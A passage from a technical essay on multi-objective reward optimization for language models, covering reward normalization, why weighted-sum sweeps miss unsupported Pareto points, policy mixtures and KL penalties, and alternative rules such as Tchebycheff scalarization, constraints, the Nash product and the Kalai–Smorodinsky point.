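The proof shows that, for any two rewards, some response has a normalized score on one that lies between the lowest and highest normalized scores on the other. This is weaker than a shared scale. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses with equal probability and $\beta$ is 1. A reward that scores them 0 and 1 becomes about −0.62 and 0.38, while a reward that scores them 0 and 10 becomes about −9.31 and 0.69. The ranges overlap, as the proof requires, but the second is 10 times as wide.

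The offset does matter for the paper's main purpose, which is to maximize whichever objective has the lowest score. Without a correction, a reward whose scores are always lower than the others would receive all the attention. With fixed weights, the offset has no effect. The paper's solution for that case multiplies the single-objective policies together, each raised to the power of its weight:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

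Each $\pi_k$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_k/\beta)$, so the product is exactly the policy that a weighted sum of the raw rewards would give. If the developers had trained each policy $k$ with its own coefficient $\beta_k$, its reward would enter the sum as $\lambda_k r_k/\beta_k$, so the training coefficients would rescale the rewards even though the operator does not.

### Where the exchange rate comes from

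These rules calculate their constants from reward scores and policies, without using how much anyone values a point of helpfulness compared with a point of harmlessness. If a tutoring service for children and a toxicology laboratory use the same reward models, data and policies, each rule gives both of them the same exchange rate at equal weights. But the tutoring service would presumably give up more helpfulness to avoid a harmful answer, so that rate cannot be right for both.

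Normalization therefore sets an exchange rate by convention and doesn't show which rate is right. The choice of dataset or set of policies is part of that convention. Rownak and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about normalization within training groups, where normalizing either before or after the weighting "preserves one object and distorts the other".

A good convention should at least give the same result when a reward is multiplied by a constant. Z-scores, min–max, the ideal–nadir range and exact ranks all meet this requirement if developers recompute the constants. The smoothed rank, the log-sigmoid, the MPO operator and the gain rule with a fixed $\beta$ do not.

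One reply is that weights can be compared as long as everyone uses the same convention. Temperatures in Celsius are comparable even though the size of a degree is arbitrary, and two research groups' weights are comparable if both groups use the same reward models, constants and $\beta$.

This is correct, but the groups have to use the same constants, not just the same method, because "z-scored" or "min–max" could refer to many different scales. If they use different constants and publish them, anyone can convert the weights and $\beta$ with the earlier change-of-scale formulas. In the example with policies D, E and F, equal weights on z-scores convert to about (0.71, 0.29) under min–max, and a $\beta$ of 0.2 converts to about 0.029.

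## Which efficient policies a sweep of weights reaches

Even with every reward on a stated scale, a developer can try all possible weights and still miss some efficient policies. Suppose policies H, M and N have average (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores of (4, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 4). None dominates another, so all three are efficient. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, their weighted sums are $4w$, 1.5 and $4(1-w)$. For every $w$, at least one of H and N has a sum of at least 2, so no weight selects M.

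### Sliding a line across the attainable set

With helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, each available policy is a point given by its average rewards. These points form the *attainable set*. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope $-w_1/w_2$. Sliding this line up and to the right without changing its slope increases the sum, so the policy with the highest sum is at the last point of the set that the line touches. M lies below the segment from H to N, so whatever the weights, H or N has a higher weighted sum than M.

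A point is *supported* if the line touches it last for at least one weight vector. M is unsupported, but the earlier policy B, at (3, 3), is supported because it lies beyond the segment between its neighbours at (4, 1) and (1, 4).

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain geometrically why weighted sums find points on all parts of a Pareto curve only when the curve is convex. They minimize their objectives, so a convex curve bulges toward the best corner. For rewards, the equivalent condition is that the attainable set, together with everything it dominates, contains the segment between any two of its points. Where this fails, the front has a dent, and the points in the dent are unsupported.

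Normalization cannot make any weights select M, because weights on a rescaled reward select the same policy as some other weights on the original scale, and none of those select M. If we multiply helpfulness by 10, the policies move to (40, 0), (15, 1.5) and (0, 4). M then comes closest to winning at weights of (1/11, 10/11), where H and N tie at about 3.64 and M scores 2.73. That is three quarters of their score, the same ratio as at equal weights before the rescaling. Stretching an axis keeps straight segments straight, so M stays below the segment that joins H and N.

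### Two tests on dented fronts

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, used fronts with known formulas so that optimization errors could not affect the results. The two criteria are costs between 0 and 1, and the dented front is $c_2 = 1 - \tfrac12 c_1 - \tfrac12 c_1^2$. For each of 99 weights from 0.01 to 0.99, Frommann picked the point with the lowest weighted sum out of 10,001 points on the curve. Every weight selected one of the two ends. At the balanced design, both costs and their weighted sum are about 0.562 whatever the weight, while the weighted sum at the better end is never more than 0.5.

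*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) studies the same problem with learning agents. In its version of Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. This version has ten efficient points. Shah and Jeewa trained agents at 11 weight settings for 400,000 steps each and averaged the results over ten trials. The weighted sum found only two efficient points, the nearest and the farthest treasure. Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, found three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps every non-dominated option instead of combining the rewards, found nine.

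The difference barely affected *hypervolume*, a common summary score that measures the area the discovered points dominate, relative to a fixed reference point. The two extreme points had a hypervolume of 777.7, which is 97 percent of the full front's 801.8.

The weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarization in the second test, a maze with three objectives and an unknown front, even though Chebyshev scalarization can in theory reach unsupported points. With 64 weight settings, the weighted sum found 12 points that did not dominate one another, while Chebyshev scalarization found 9. The hypervolumes were 71.4 and 49, respectively.

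### Randomizing between policies fills the dent

If a developer sends each request to H or N by tossing a fair coin, the average scores are (2, 2). This mixture dominates M, so M is efficient only if the developer can't randomize between policies.

The same is true of the submarine, where one of the ten efficient points scores 6.78 for treasure and −7.46 for time, with later rewards discounted. An agent that went to the farthest treasure on about a third of its trips and to the nearest on the rest would average the same 6.78 for treasure but only about −3.5 for time. The efficient points in Frommann's test and the submarine test form dents because the tests compare fixed designs or fixed routes.

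A language model normally samples its responses, so it already randomizes. Its expected reward is

$$R_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x, y)$$

which is linear in the probabilities. If we mix policies $\pi$ and $\rho$ in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the mixture's expected rewards are $\lambda R_i(\pi) + (1-\lambda) R_i(\rho)$ on every objective. The attainable set therefore contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the front has no dents.

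*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps. It proves that the attainable set over all stochastic policies is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, and that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum for some strictly positive weights. It also shows that, for deterministic policies, weighted sums can miss some of the Pareto set.

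#### Why mixing still works one token at a time

Because a language model writes token by token, averaging two models' next-token probabilities is different from picking one model at random to write each response. Suppose a response has two parts, an opening and a body. H always writes "Sure" followed by instructions, which scores (4, 0). N always writes "Sorry" followed by a refusal, which scores (0, 4). A mismatched response, such as "Sure" followed by a refusal, scores (0, 0). If a model picks each part from H or N with equal probability, independently of the other part, half of its responses are mismatched and its average score is only (1, 1).

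The solution is to average how often each policy makes each choice, instead of averaging the choices themselves. An *occupancy measure* $\mu(s, a)$ records how often a policy is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$. For a language model, $s$ is the prompt and the text so far, $a$ is the next token, and $\mu(s, a)$ is the probability of writing that text followed by that token. Three facts give the result:

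1. The only conditions on $\mu$ are linear. Its values cannot be negative, and the probability of reaching a piece of text must equal the total probability of everything that can come next. The average of two valid occupancy measures is therefore valid too.
2. Any valid $\mu$ comes from an actual policy, $\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(s, a) / \sum_{a'} \mu(s, a')$.
3. Expected reward is a sum of rewards multiplied by $\mu$, so it is linear in $\mu$.

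In the example, the average occupancy measure assigns probability one half to "Sure" followed by instructions and one half to "Sorry" followed by a refusal. By the second fact, the policy always writes instructions after "Sure" and always refuses after "Sorry". It never produces a mismatched response, and the average is (2, 2).

#### A front without gaps can still produce a sparse sweep

At equal weights, H, N and every mixture of them have a weighted sum of 2. At any other weights, either H or N alone has the highest sum. The mixtures are supported, but no weights give a mixture a higher sum than both H and N, so a developer who sweeps the weights may get only H and N. Qiu and colleagues regard this as poor control over the solution, because one weight vector corresponds to a whole edge of the front.

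A sweep of weights can miss most of a front. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) studies systems that run indefinitely and incur a cost at every step. It proves that the front consists of flat pieces, that each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, and that policies at neighbouring corners differ in one state. A policy can reach any point on the edge between two corners by randomizing in that state alone. But for every weight vector, some deterministic policy is optimal, so an optimizer that returns one solution per weight may never return a randomized policy.

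### The KL penalty removes the ties

The KL penalty is not linear in the probabilities. Jiang and colleagues, in their work on SURF, therefore use the penalized objectives described earlier, $f_i = R_i - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Because the weights sum to one, the weighted sum of these objectives is the usual training objective. In terms of occupancy measures, the penalty is

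$$\beta \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, \log \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu(s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}, \qquad \mu(s) = \sum_{a} \mu(s,a)$$

This function is convex, so the penalty for a weighted average of two occupancy measures is at most the same weighted average of their penalties. The mixture therefore does at least as well on every $f_i$ as the same weighted average of the two policies' values, so the front cannot curve inward.

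Jiang and colleagues conclude that each weight selects exactly one policy and that a sweep reaches the whole front. Their proof assumes that the policy visits every state often enough, and it concerns the front of the penalized objectives at one value of $\beta$. Policies on that front generally fall short of the best available trade-offs in reward alone.

Suppose the model chooses among three responses that score (4, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 4), the reference policy makes them equally likely, and $\beta$ is 1. At equal weights, the softmax formula gives probabilities of about 38, 23 and 38 percent. The expected rewards are about (1.88, 1.88), a little below the (2, 2) of an even mixture of the outer responses. As the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.6, the expected rewards move smoothly to about (2.48, 1.30) instead of jumping to (4, 0).

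An unsupported response can remain the most common one. If the reference policy produces the middle response 90 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the trained policy at equal weights still produces the middle response about 85 percent of the time. The penalty keeps it common even though both alternatives have higher weighted rewards.

### Where gaps can remain

The convexity argument needs every stochastic policy to be available, and it needs objectives that are averages over responses. Neither condition always holds.

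#### Deterministic policies

A model that always writes its most probable next token is deterministic, so for a single prompt it can give only one of H, M and N, and the dent returns. The dent shrinks when scores are averaged over many prompts. If two prompts have the same three possible responses, the model can answer one with H and the other with N, for an average of (2, 2). More prompts allow finer mixtures, so on a large test set, determinism alone probably leaves only small gaps in the average scores.

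#### Restricted parameterizations

Developers often train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Others interpolate between the parameters of two trained models. In both cases, the restricted model may be unable to represent the mixture of two policies.

The "Sure" and "Sorry" example shows how this can create a dent. If a model cannot take its opening into account when it chooses the body, and it makes the compliant choice with probability $p$ each time, its average scores are $(4p^2,\, 4(1-p)^2)$. No model with the same restriction can dominate these scores, so every value of $p$ is efficient. But the weighted sum is a convex function of $p$, so its maximum is at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ for every weight.

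Shu, Shang and colleagues use weighted sums in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) because Haoye Lu, Herman and Yu proved in 2023 that the attainable set is convex when all stationary policies (those that follow the same rule at every step) are available. The 2024 method searches a much smaller set, because a second network turns each weight vector into the parameters of a robot controller, and these parameters vary only within a 10-dimensional subspace. The theorem does not cover this restriction. Even if the method missed some efficient policies, it had the best overall results of the three compared on seven robot-control problems.

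Interpolation did much worse in Jiang and colleagues' summarization experiment. Interpolating between two specialists' adapters gave a hypervolume of 0.75, while training separately at evenly spaced weights gave 3.76. They suggest that the small model and short training may have contributed. The interpolated models fell well short of the front, so they were not efficient, and we can't tell from this result whether the front has a dent.

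If a restricted family has a dent, a developer can still fill it by sending each request at random to one of two trained models. Varying the probability of choosing each model reaches every average on the segment between them, whatever their architecture, but the developer has to host both.

#### Metrics that are not averages

Suppose a developer measures harmlessness by the worst response in a large sample. A coin-toss mixture of H and N then scores 0 on harmlessness, because some of its responses come from H. M scores 1.5 if all its responses are equally harmless, so the mixture no longer dominates it.

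Costs can also depend non-linearly on an average. In an example from Luo and Pappas, a sensor's hardware ages disproportionately faster as it transmits more often. If a user's total cost rises whenever any one objective's average cost rises, the best policy is still on the Pareto front, but it may be a mixture of as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. No fixed weights single out such a mixture.

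#### Compromise within each response

Under the coin toss, a person who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix gets either a full list or a refusal. M might name the main dangers and leave out the details that would help someone misuse them. The coin toss has better averages, but a user who wants a sensible answer every time could reasonably prefer M.

We can include this preference in the rewards. If low scores hurt more than high scores help, we might take the square root of each score. The three responses then score (2, 0), (1.22, 1.22) and (0, 2), and the coin toss averages (1, 1). M now dominates the coin toss, and equal weights select it. The log-sigmoid transformation can also turn an unsupported response into a supported one.

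### What "provably" refers to in recent papers

Several recent papers argue against fixed weights because they miss unsupported points. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that linear scalarization with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". *One Model for All* says it often fails in non-convex regions, and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it is limited to convex ones.

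These statements are correct for any front that has a dent, but they don't establish that the fronts in language model alignment have dents. Lu and colleagues argue correctly that sampling from a parameterized policy creates a highly non-linear and non-convex mapping from parameters to objectives, but such a mapping can still produce a convex attainable set. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ gives response H probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ and response N the rest. The expected rewards are non-linear in $\theta$, but they trace the straight segment $(4p,\, 4(1-p))$.

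Qiu and colleagues allow every stochastic policy, measure expected rewards and consider exact optima. Lu and colleagues consider a particular network after limited training, where nothing guarantees convexity. Language model developers are in Lu and colleagues' situation, so a sweep of weights could miss some efficient policies, but someone would have to show that it does.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With the REINFORCE algorithm and weights that favoured accuracy, their hypervolume-guided method raised average accuracy from 0.789 under fixed weights to 0.805 and clarity from 0.977 to 0.988, while shortening responses from 837 to 827 tokens. If a policy exactly maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights, no other policy can match it on every objective and beat it on at least one. So probably either the fixed-weight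 training stopped short of its optimum, or the test results differ from what it optimized.

This method also keeps the exchange rate fixed, because it multiplies the whole weighted reward by one factor and so leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged. The factor is between 0.5 and 2, and is larger when the latest model extends the known front. With GRPO in its usual form, the factor should have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. Yet the GRPO results improved too, with accuracy rising from 0.832 to 0.850 under the same weights, so some of the gains may be due to chance. The second method does change the weights during training, and its reported fronts dominate those of three fixed-weight baselines.

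*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that weighted sums explored the Pareto front irregularly when used to choose training data for alignment. It attributes this to the non-convexity of networks with billions of parameters and concludes that linear scalarization is ineffective for such networks. Irregular results could come from a non-convex part of the front, but incomplete training would also produce them, as would a convex front where equal steps in weight produce unequal steps in reward.

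Checking whether any trained model lies below the segment between two others would help distinguish these explanations. Randomly choosing between those two beats such a model on average, but if it is still efficient among the individual models, it is an unsupported point of that family. If thorough training turns up no unsupported points, there is little reason to blame the weighted sum for missing part of the front.

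### Why even weights produce uneven points

Das and Dennis also explain why an even spread of points often requires very uneven weights, even on a smooth convex front. A weight vector selects the point where the front has the same slope as the sliding line. A nearly straight stretch has almost the same slope throughout, so a tiny change in weight moves the selected point from one end to the other. At a sharp bend the slope changes quickly, so a wide range of weights selects nearly the same point.

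Frommann's convex front is a good illustration. Its formula is

$$c_2 = \frac43\left[\frac{1}{(1+c_1)^2} - \frac14\right]$$

and its slope runs from −8/3 at one end to −1/3 at the other. With $w$ as the weight on $c_1$, only ratios $w/(1-w)$ between 1/3 and 8/3 select a point between the ends. That leaves 52 of the 99 weights selecting an end, even though every point on the curve is supported. If we multiply $c_1$ by 10, the number rises to 81, and 78 of those select the same end. Frommann accordingly treats the points a method can reach and how densely its settings cover them as separate properties.

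#### The speed along a penalized front

Jiang and colleagues' formula, given earlier, describes how quickly a policy moves along the front. It applies to a *bandit*, a problem with a single decision, such as choosing a whole response to one prompt. To derive the formula, let $V$ be the variance of $r_1 - r_2$ over the current policy's responses, and let $w$ be the weight on the first objective.

The penalty is the same in both objectives, so it cancels from $f_1 - f_2$, which grows at the rate $V/\beta$. At the optimum, a small change in policy leaves the weighted sum unchanged to first order, so

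$$w\,\frac{df_1}{dw} + (1-w)\,\frac{df_2}{dw} = 0$$

Together these give $df_1/dw = (1-w)V/\beta$ and $df_2/dw = -wV/\beta$. The speed is the length of this pair, $v(w) = \frac{V}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$.

The square root only ranges from about 0.71 to 1, so most of the unevenness comes from the variance $V$. The variance is high when the policy spreads its probability across responses with very different trade-offs, and close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one response. Points bunch together at the weights where the variance is close to zero.

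A policy chooses between two responses that score (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$. The table gives the probability of the first response before and after we multiply the first reward by 4.

| Weight on reward 1 | Original scale | Reward 1 × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 99.3% |
| 0.4 | 12% | >99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | >99.9% |
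| 0.6 | 88% | >99.9% |
| 0.7 | 98% | >99.9% |

On the original scale, the policy changes mostly between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the other weights produce policies close to one of the two extremes. After rescaling, nearly all the change happens between 0.1 and 0.3. The weight at which the responses tie moves from 1/2 to 1/5, and the transition becomes narrower because the rewards are larger relative to $\beta$. In a sweep of eleven evenly spaced weights, the eight from 0.3 upward now produce almost the same policy.

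### Choosing weights for even spacing

SURF, short for Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front, adjusts the weights to counteract this bunching:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a policy briefly at each one.
2. Measure the distance between the rewards of neighbouring policies, and add up these distances to estimate how far along the front each weight falls.
3. Choose new weights that should divide the front into equal lengths.
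4. Continue training from the previous policies at the new weights, and repeat.

Each round moves only part of the way to the new estimate, to limit the effect of noisy measurements. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their convexity and smoothness assumptions, the error in the estimate shrinks to a limit that falls with the square of the number of segments.

A Reddit summarization experiment compared SURF with evenly spaced weights, training only adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Both methods got the same amount of training, with 12 passes at each weight setting after a shared start of 10 passes. Unevenness, measured as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring points divided by the average gap, was 0.65 with evenly spaced weights and 0.30 with SURF. The ratio of the longest gap to the shortest fell from 5.9 to 2.9 with SURF, though SURF's ratio had a standard deviation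 of 5.4.

Hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03, an increase of less than one standard deviation. The standard deviations come from ten evaluation batches of 64 prompts, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained. The improvement in spacing is more convincing because it also appeared on simpler tasks, where it was larger. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure, the ratio of the longest gap to the shortest fell from 17.2 to 1.45.

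Whether policies are evenly spaced depends on the reward scales. Policies A, B and C, at (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), are evenly spaced, with neighbours about 2.24 apart. If we multiply helpfulness, the first coordinate, by 10, the distances become about 10.2 and 20.0, so the second gap is nearly twice the first. A spacing variation of 0.30 therefore applies only to the units in which the researchers measured the rewards.

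Jiang and colleagues also suggest letting users state a preference as a position along the front, such as halfway, which SURF would convert to a weight. This avoids the bunching, but the policy at a given position still depends on the units. If the front consists of the straight segments joining A, B and C, the halfway point is B on the original scale. After helpfulness is multiplied by 10, the halfway point is a mixture of about three quarters B and one quarter C.

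## Ways to select a policy other than a weighted sum

A weighted sum cannot select an unsupported point, and rescaling a reward can change which policy it selects. Several other rules avoid one or both of these problems. We can compare them on policies H, M and N from the previous section, which score (4, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 4) for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only M is unsupported.

### Tchebycheff scalarization

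*Tchebycheff scalarization*, which appeared earlier under the spelling Chebyshev, minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from a reference point:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_i\; w_i\,\big(z_i - R_i(\pi)\big)$$

According to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), the reference value $z_i$ is usually the best value of objective $i$, so the reference point for H, M and N is (4, 4). The table shows the largest weighted shortfall at equal weights, before and after we multiply helpfulness by 10.

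| Policy | Shortfalls | Largest weighted shortfall | After helpfulness × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | (0, 4) | 2 | **2** |
| M | (2.5, 2.5) | **1.25** | 12.5 |
| N | (4, 0) | 2 | 20 |

The rule selects M on the original scale, so it can select unsupported points. After the rescaling, the same weights select H. Weights of (1/11, 10/11), which follow from the conversion formula for weighted sums, select M again.

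Tchebycheff weights set the ratio between the shortfalls, not the rate at which one reward is exchanged for the other. Suppose the developer can mix H and N, using H with probability $p$. The shortfalls in helpfulness and harmlessness are then $4(1-p)$ and $4p$, and the best mixture makes the weighted shortfalls equal. Weights of (0.7, 0.3) give $p = 0.7$ and average rewards of (2.8, 1.2), even though the mixtures trade helpfulness for harmlessness one for one at every $p$. If we multiply helpfulness by 10, the same weights give $p \approx 0.96$.

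Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarization because it gives this control over mixtures, which a weighted sum lacks. They prove that, across all strictly positive weights, its solutions are exactly the *weakly* Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those that no other policy beats on every objective at once. The result holds for deterministic and stochastic policies. (Their version adds a small constant to each $z_i$.)

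Weak optimality allows some dominated policies. In one of their examples, one action scores (0.8, 0.2) and another scores (0.8, 0.7). The first is still weakly optimal because the second ties with it on one objective. But they also prove that a unique solution is always Pareto-optimal, and that some subset of the weights selects every Pareto-optimal policy and no dominated ones. Their learning algorithms work only for stochastic policies, and they leave the deterministic case open.

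Training with the rule is difficult because only the worst objective affects each update. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, explain that the direction of training can jump when a different objective becomes the worst. A common remedy replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - R_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

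When $\mu$ is small, this is close to the true maximum. When $\mu$ is large, it ranks policies almost as a weighted sum does, so it can no longer select the unsupported points. For H, M and N at equal weights, it selects M only when $\mu$ is below about 1.9. Like $\beta$, $\mu$ is in units of weighted reward, so doubling both rewards has the same effect as halving $\mu$.

Murillo-González and colleagues therefore rescale each reward by its running minimum and maximum before applying the formula. This removes the original units, but the weights now depend on the range of rewards seen so far in training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the smooth rule to policies that must satisfy safety constraints and proves that it still covers the whole front of safe policies.

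Lu and Jiang included smooth Tchebycheff scalarization in their mathematics experiments. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, it finished with an accuracy of 0.44, slightly above the 0.42 of their own covariance-based controller, but its responses were three to four times as long. Accuracy still fell by at least 0.10 from its peak during training, even though the method can in theory reach more of the front than a weighted sum.

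### Constraints

A developer can also maximize helpfulness among the policies whose harmlessness is at least some floor $b$. With a floor of 1, H is ineligible and M is more helpful than N, so this rule also selects M.

Any efficient policy can be selected by setting floors on all but one objective and maximizing the remaining one. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, state this result for any number of objectives, with each floor set to the policy's own score on that objective. If another policy met those floors and scored higher on the remaining objective, it would dominate the first, which would then not be efficient.

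Choosing a floor without knowing the front is harder. In our example, floors above 0 and up to 1.5 select M, and floors above 1.5 and up to 4 select N. No policy meets a floor above 4, and a floor of 0 or less has no effect. De Weer and colleagues report both problems in the design of structures such as beams.

Multiplying helpfulness by 10 doesn't change the choice, because the rule only ranks policies on helpfulness. Multiplying harmlessness by 10 requires a floor of 10 instead of 1. It may seem too generous to say that the rule survives rescaling, since developers can convert weights as well. But a floor is visibly an amount of reward, and only a change to that reward affects it. A weight vector needs converting when either reward changes, and nothing in the numbers shows that it has units. (If the objective includes a KL penalty, rescaling helpfulness still requires a new $\beta$.)

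A floor also depends on the reward's zero point, which doesn't affect the policy a weighted sum selects. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) subtracts each floor from its reward and requires the average result to be at least zero, so the amount subtracted expresses the developer's preference.

#### The exchange rate becomes a result

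To enforce a floor on one reward, algorithms usually add that reward to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$ and adjust $\lambda$ until the policy just meets the floor. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a similar multiplier to enforce a ceiling on harmfulness instead. A model generates several responses, and the method keeps the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is helpfulness and $c$ is harmfulness. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, values of $\lambda$ below the calibrated value let harmfulness exceed the ceiling, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

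The multiplier $\lambda$ is an exchange rate, in points of helpfulness per point of harmfulness. The developer sets the limit on harmfulness, and the algorithm calculates $\lambda$. If we multiply the harmfulness scores and the limit by 10, $\lambda$ falls to a tenth of its value and the selected responses stay the same. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) maximizes one reward subject to thresholds on the others, and the multiplier is zero for any threshold that the policy exceeds.

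However, for any fixed $\lambda$, the method still maximizes a weighted sum, so an algorithm that only adjusts $\lambda$ never selects M, even though M is the correct answer for a floor of 1. If the developer can randomize, using H three quarters of the time meets the same floor with a helpfulness of 3, twice that of M. With a KL penalty and every stochastic policy available, maximizing the weighted sum at the right $\lambda$ does give the correct answer, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* relies on this to compute its solution from the multipliers.

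#### What does a floor of 1.5 mean?

A limit on an objective is easy to interpret when the objective measures something familiar, such as the share of steps on dangerous squares. Reward-model scores have no familiar unit, so a user who cannot say what a weight of 0.3 on harmlessness means will probably also struggle to interpret "harmlessness of at least 1.5".

A developer can also state the floor in terms of people's choices. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that the probability of a preference rises with the reward, and finds that constraints on preferences are equivalent to constraints on rewards with suitably converted thresholds. A developer could then require, for example, that people judge the new model's response less harmful than the old one's at least 60 percent of the time. Doubling the reward model's scores doesn't change that requirement, so the developer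 can set it without knowing the scale of the scores, but still has to know what percentage is enough.

### The Nash product

The *Nash product* comes from bargaining theory, where it determines how two parties should divide the gains from an agreement. It needs a fallback point $d$, which contains the reward each objective gets if there is no agreement. Among the policies that improve on the fallback for every objective, the rule selects the one that maximizes

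$$\prod_i \big(R_i(\pi) - d_i\big)$$

If we replace each reward by $a_i R_i + b_i$ and convert the fallback in the same way, the product becomes

$$\prod_i \big(a_i R_i + b_i - a_i d_i - b_i\big) = \Big(\prod_i a_i\Big)\prod_i \big(R_i - d_i\big)$$

The first factor is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is chosen. With a fallback of (0, 0), the products for H, M and N are 0, 2.25 and 0, and the rule selects M on any scale.

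Weights can enter as exponents, as in $\prod_i (R_i - d_i)^{w_i}$. Rescaling a reward again only multiplies the product by a constant. With mixtures of H and N, weights of (0.7, 0.3) select $p = 0.7$, as Tchebycheff scalarization did, but now $p$ stays at 0.7 when we multiply helpfulness by 10. The weights relate percentage changes in the gains, so a 1 percent increase in the gain on helpfulness offsets a decrease of about 2.33 percent in the gain on harmlessness. Percentage changes don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so these weights have a meaning without a stated scale, provided the fallback $d_i$ is stated.

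Taking logarithms gives the objective $\sum_i w_i \log(R_i - d_i)$, and rescaling only adds a constant to it. If the developer subtracts a KL penalty from this objective, $\beta$ doesn't need to change after rescaling either.

With a fixed fallback, the rule cannot select every unsupported point. Suppose the policies are (4, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 4), with a fallback of (0, 0). The products are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.4, and no choice of exponents selects the middle policy. Raising the fallback to (0.4, 0.4) makes the middle policy the only eligible one, but the fallback then serves as a floor on each objective.

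#### Choosing the fallback

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the fallback as something "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit". Suppose policies A, B and C score (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), and the rule selects the policy with the largest product of gains over the fallback. If the fallback is (0, 0), the rule selects B. If the fallback is (2.9, 0), it selects A, whose product is 1.1 against 0.3 for B, and C is ineligible because its first score is below the fallback.

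In alignment, the reference policy's rewards would be a natural fallback. They rescale automatically with each reward and require no specialist models. But this choice rules out any policy even slightly less harmless than the reference, however much more helpful it is. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) instead computes the fallback in a first, competitive phase of training, then maximizes the product of the improvements over it.

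Maximizing the product of gains ignores scale, which is a disadvantage when the rewards share a meaningful unit. Suppose two rewards count satisfied users in two groups, and the current gains are 100 and 1. Satisfying one more user in the second group doubles the product, and so does satisfying 100 more in the first. A developer who values users equally should add the counts instead.

The rule is also sensitive to nonlinear transformations. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* considers two people dividing a pie, where one values a share $x$ at $x$ and the other, who is risk-averse, values the remainder at $\sqrt{1-x}$. Maximizing the product $x\sqrt{1-x}$ gives the first person two thirds of the pie, whereas each would get half if the second person valued the remainder at $1-x$.

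### The Kalai–Smorodinsky point

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also comes from bargaining theory. Draw a straight line from the fallback to the ideal point, and select the point where it meets the front. There, every objective has achieved the same fraction of its possible gain:

$$\frac{R_1 - d_1}{R_1^{\text{ideal}} - d_1} = \frac{R_2 - d_2}{R_2^{\text{ideal}} - d_2}$$

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) restates the standard result that, for two parties and a convex set of options, maximin relative improvement is the only solution that is Pareto-optimal, treats the parties symmetrically, is unaffected by scale, and never leaves a party worse off when that party's options improve.

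Gaudrie, le Riche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part*, use the nadir point as the fallback and call the result the centre of the front. Their proof that it survives rescaling has three steps:

1. The line meets the front at most once. Of any two points on the line, one is better on every objective, and the front contains no dominated points.
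2. The centre is a weighted average of the ideal and nadir points, $C = t\,I + (1-t)\,N$, for some $t$ between 0 and 1.
3. Rescaling turns the ideal and nadir points into the new ideal and nadir points. The rescaled centre is the same weighted average of these, so it lies on both the new line and the new front.

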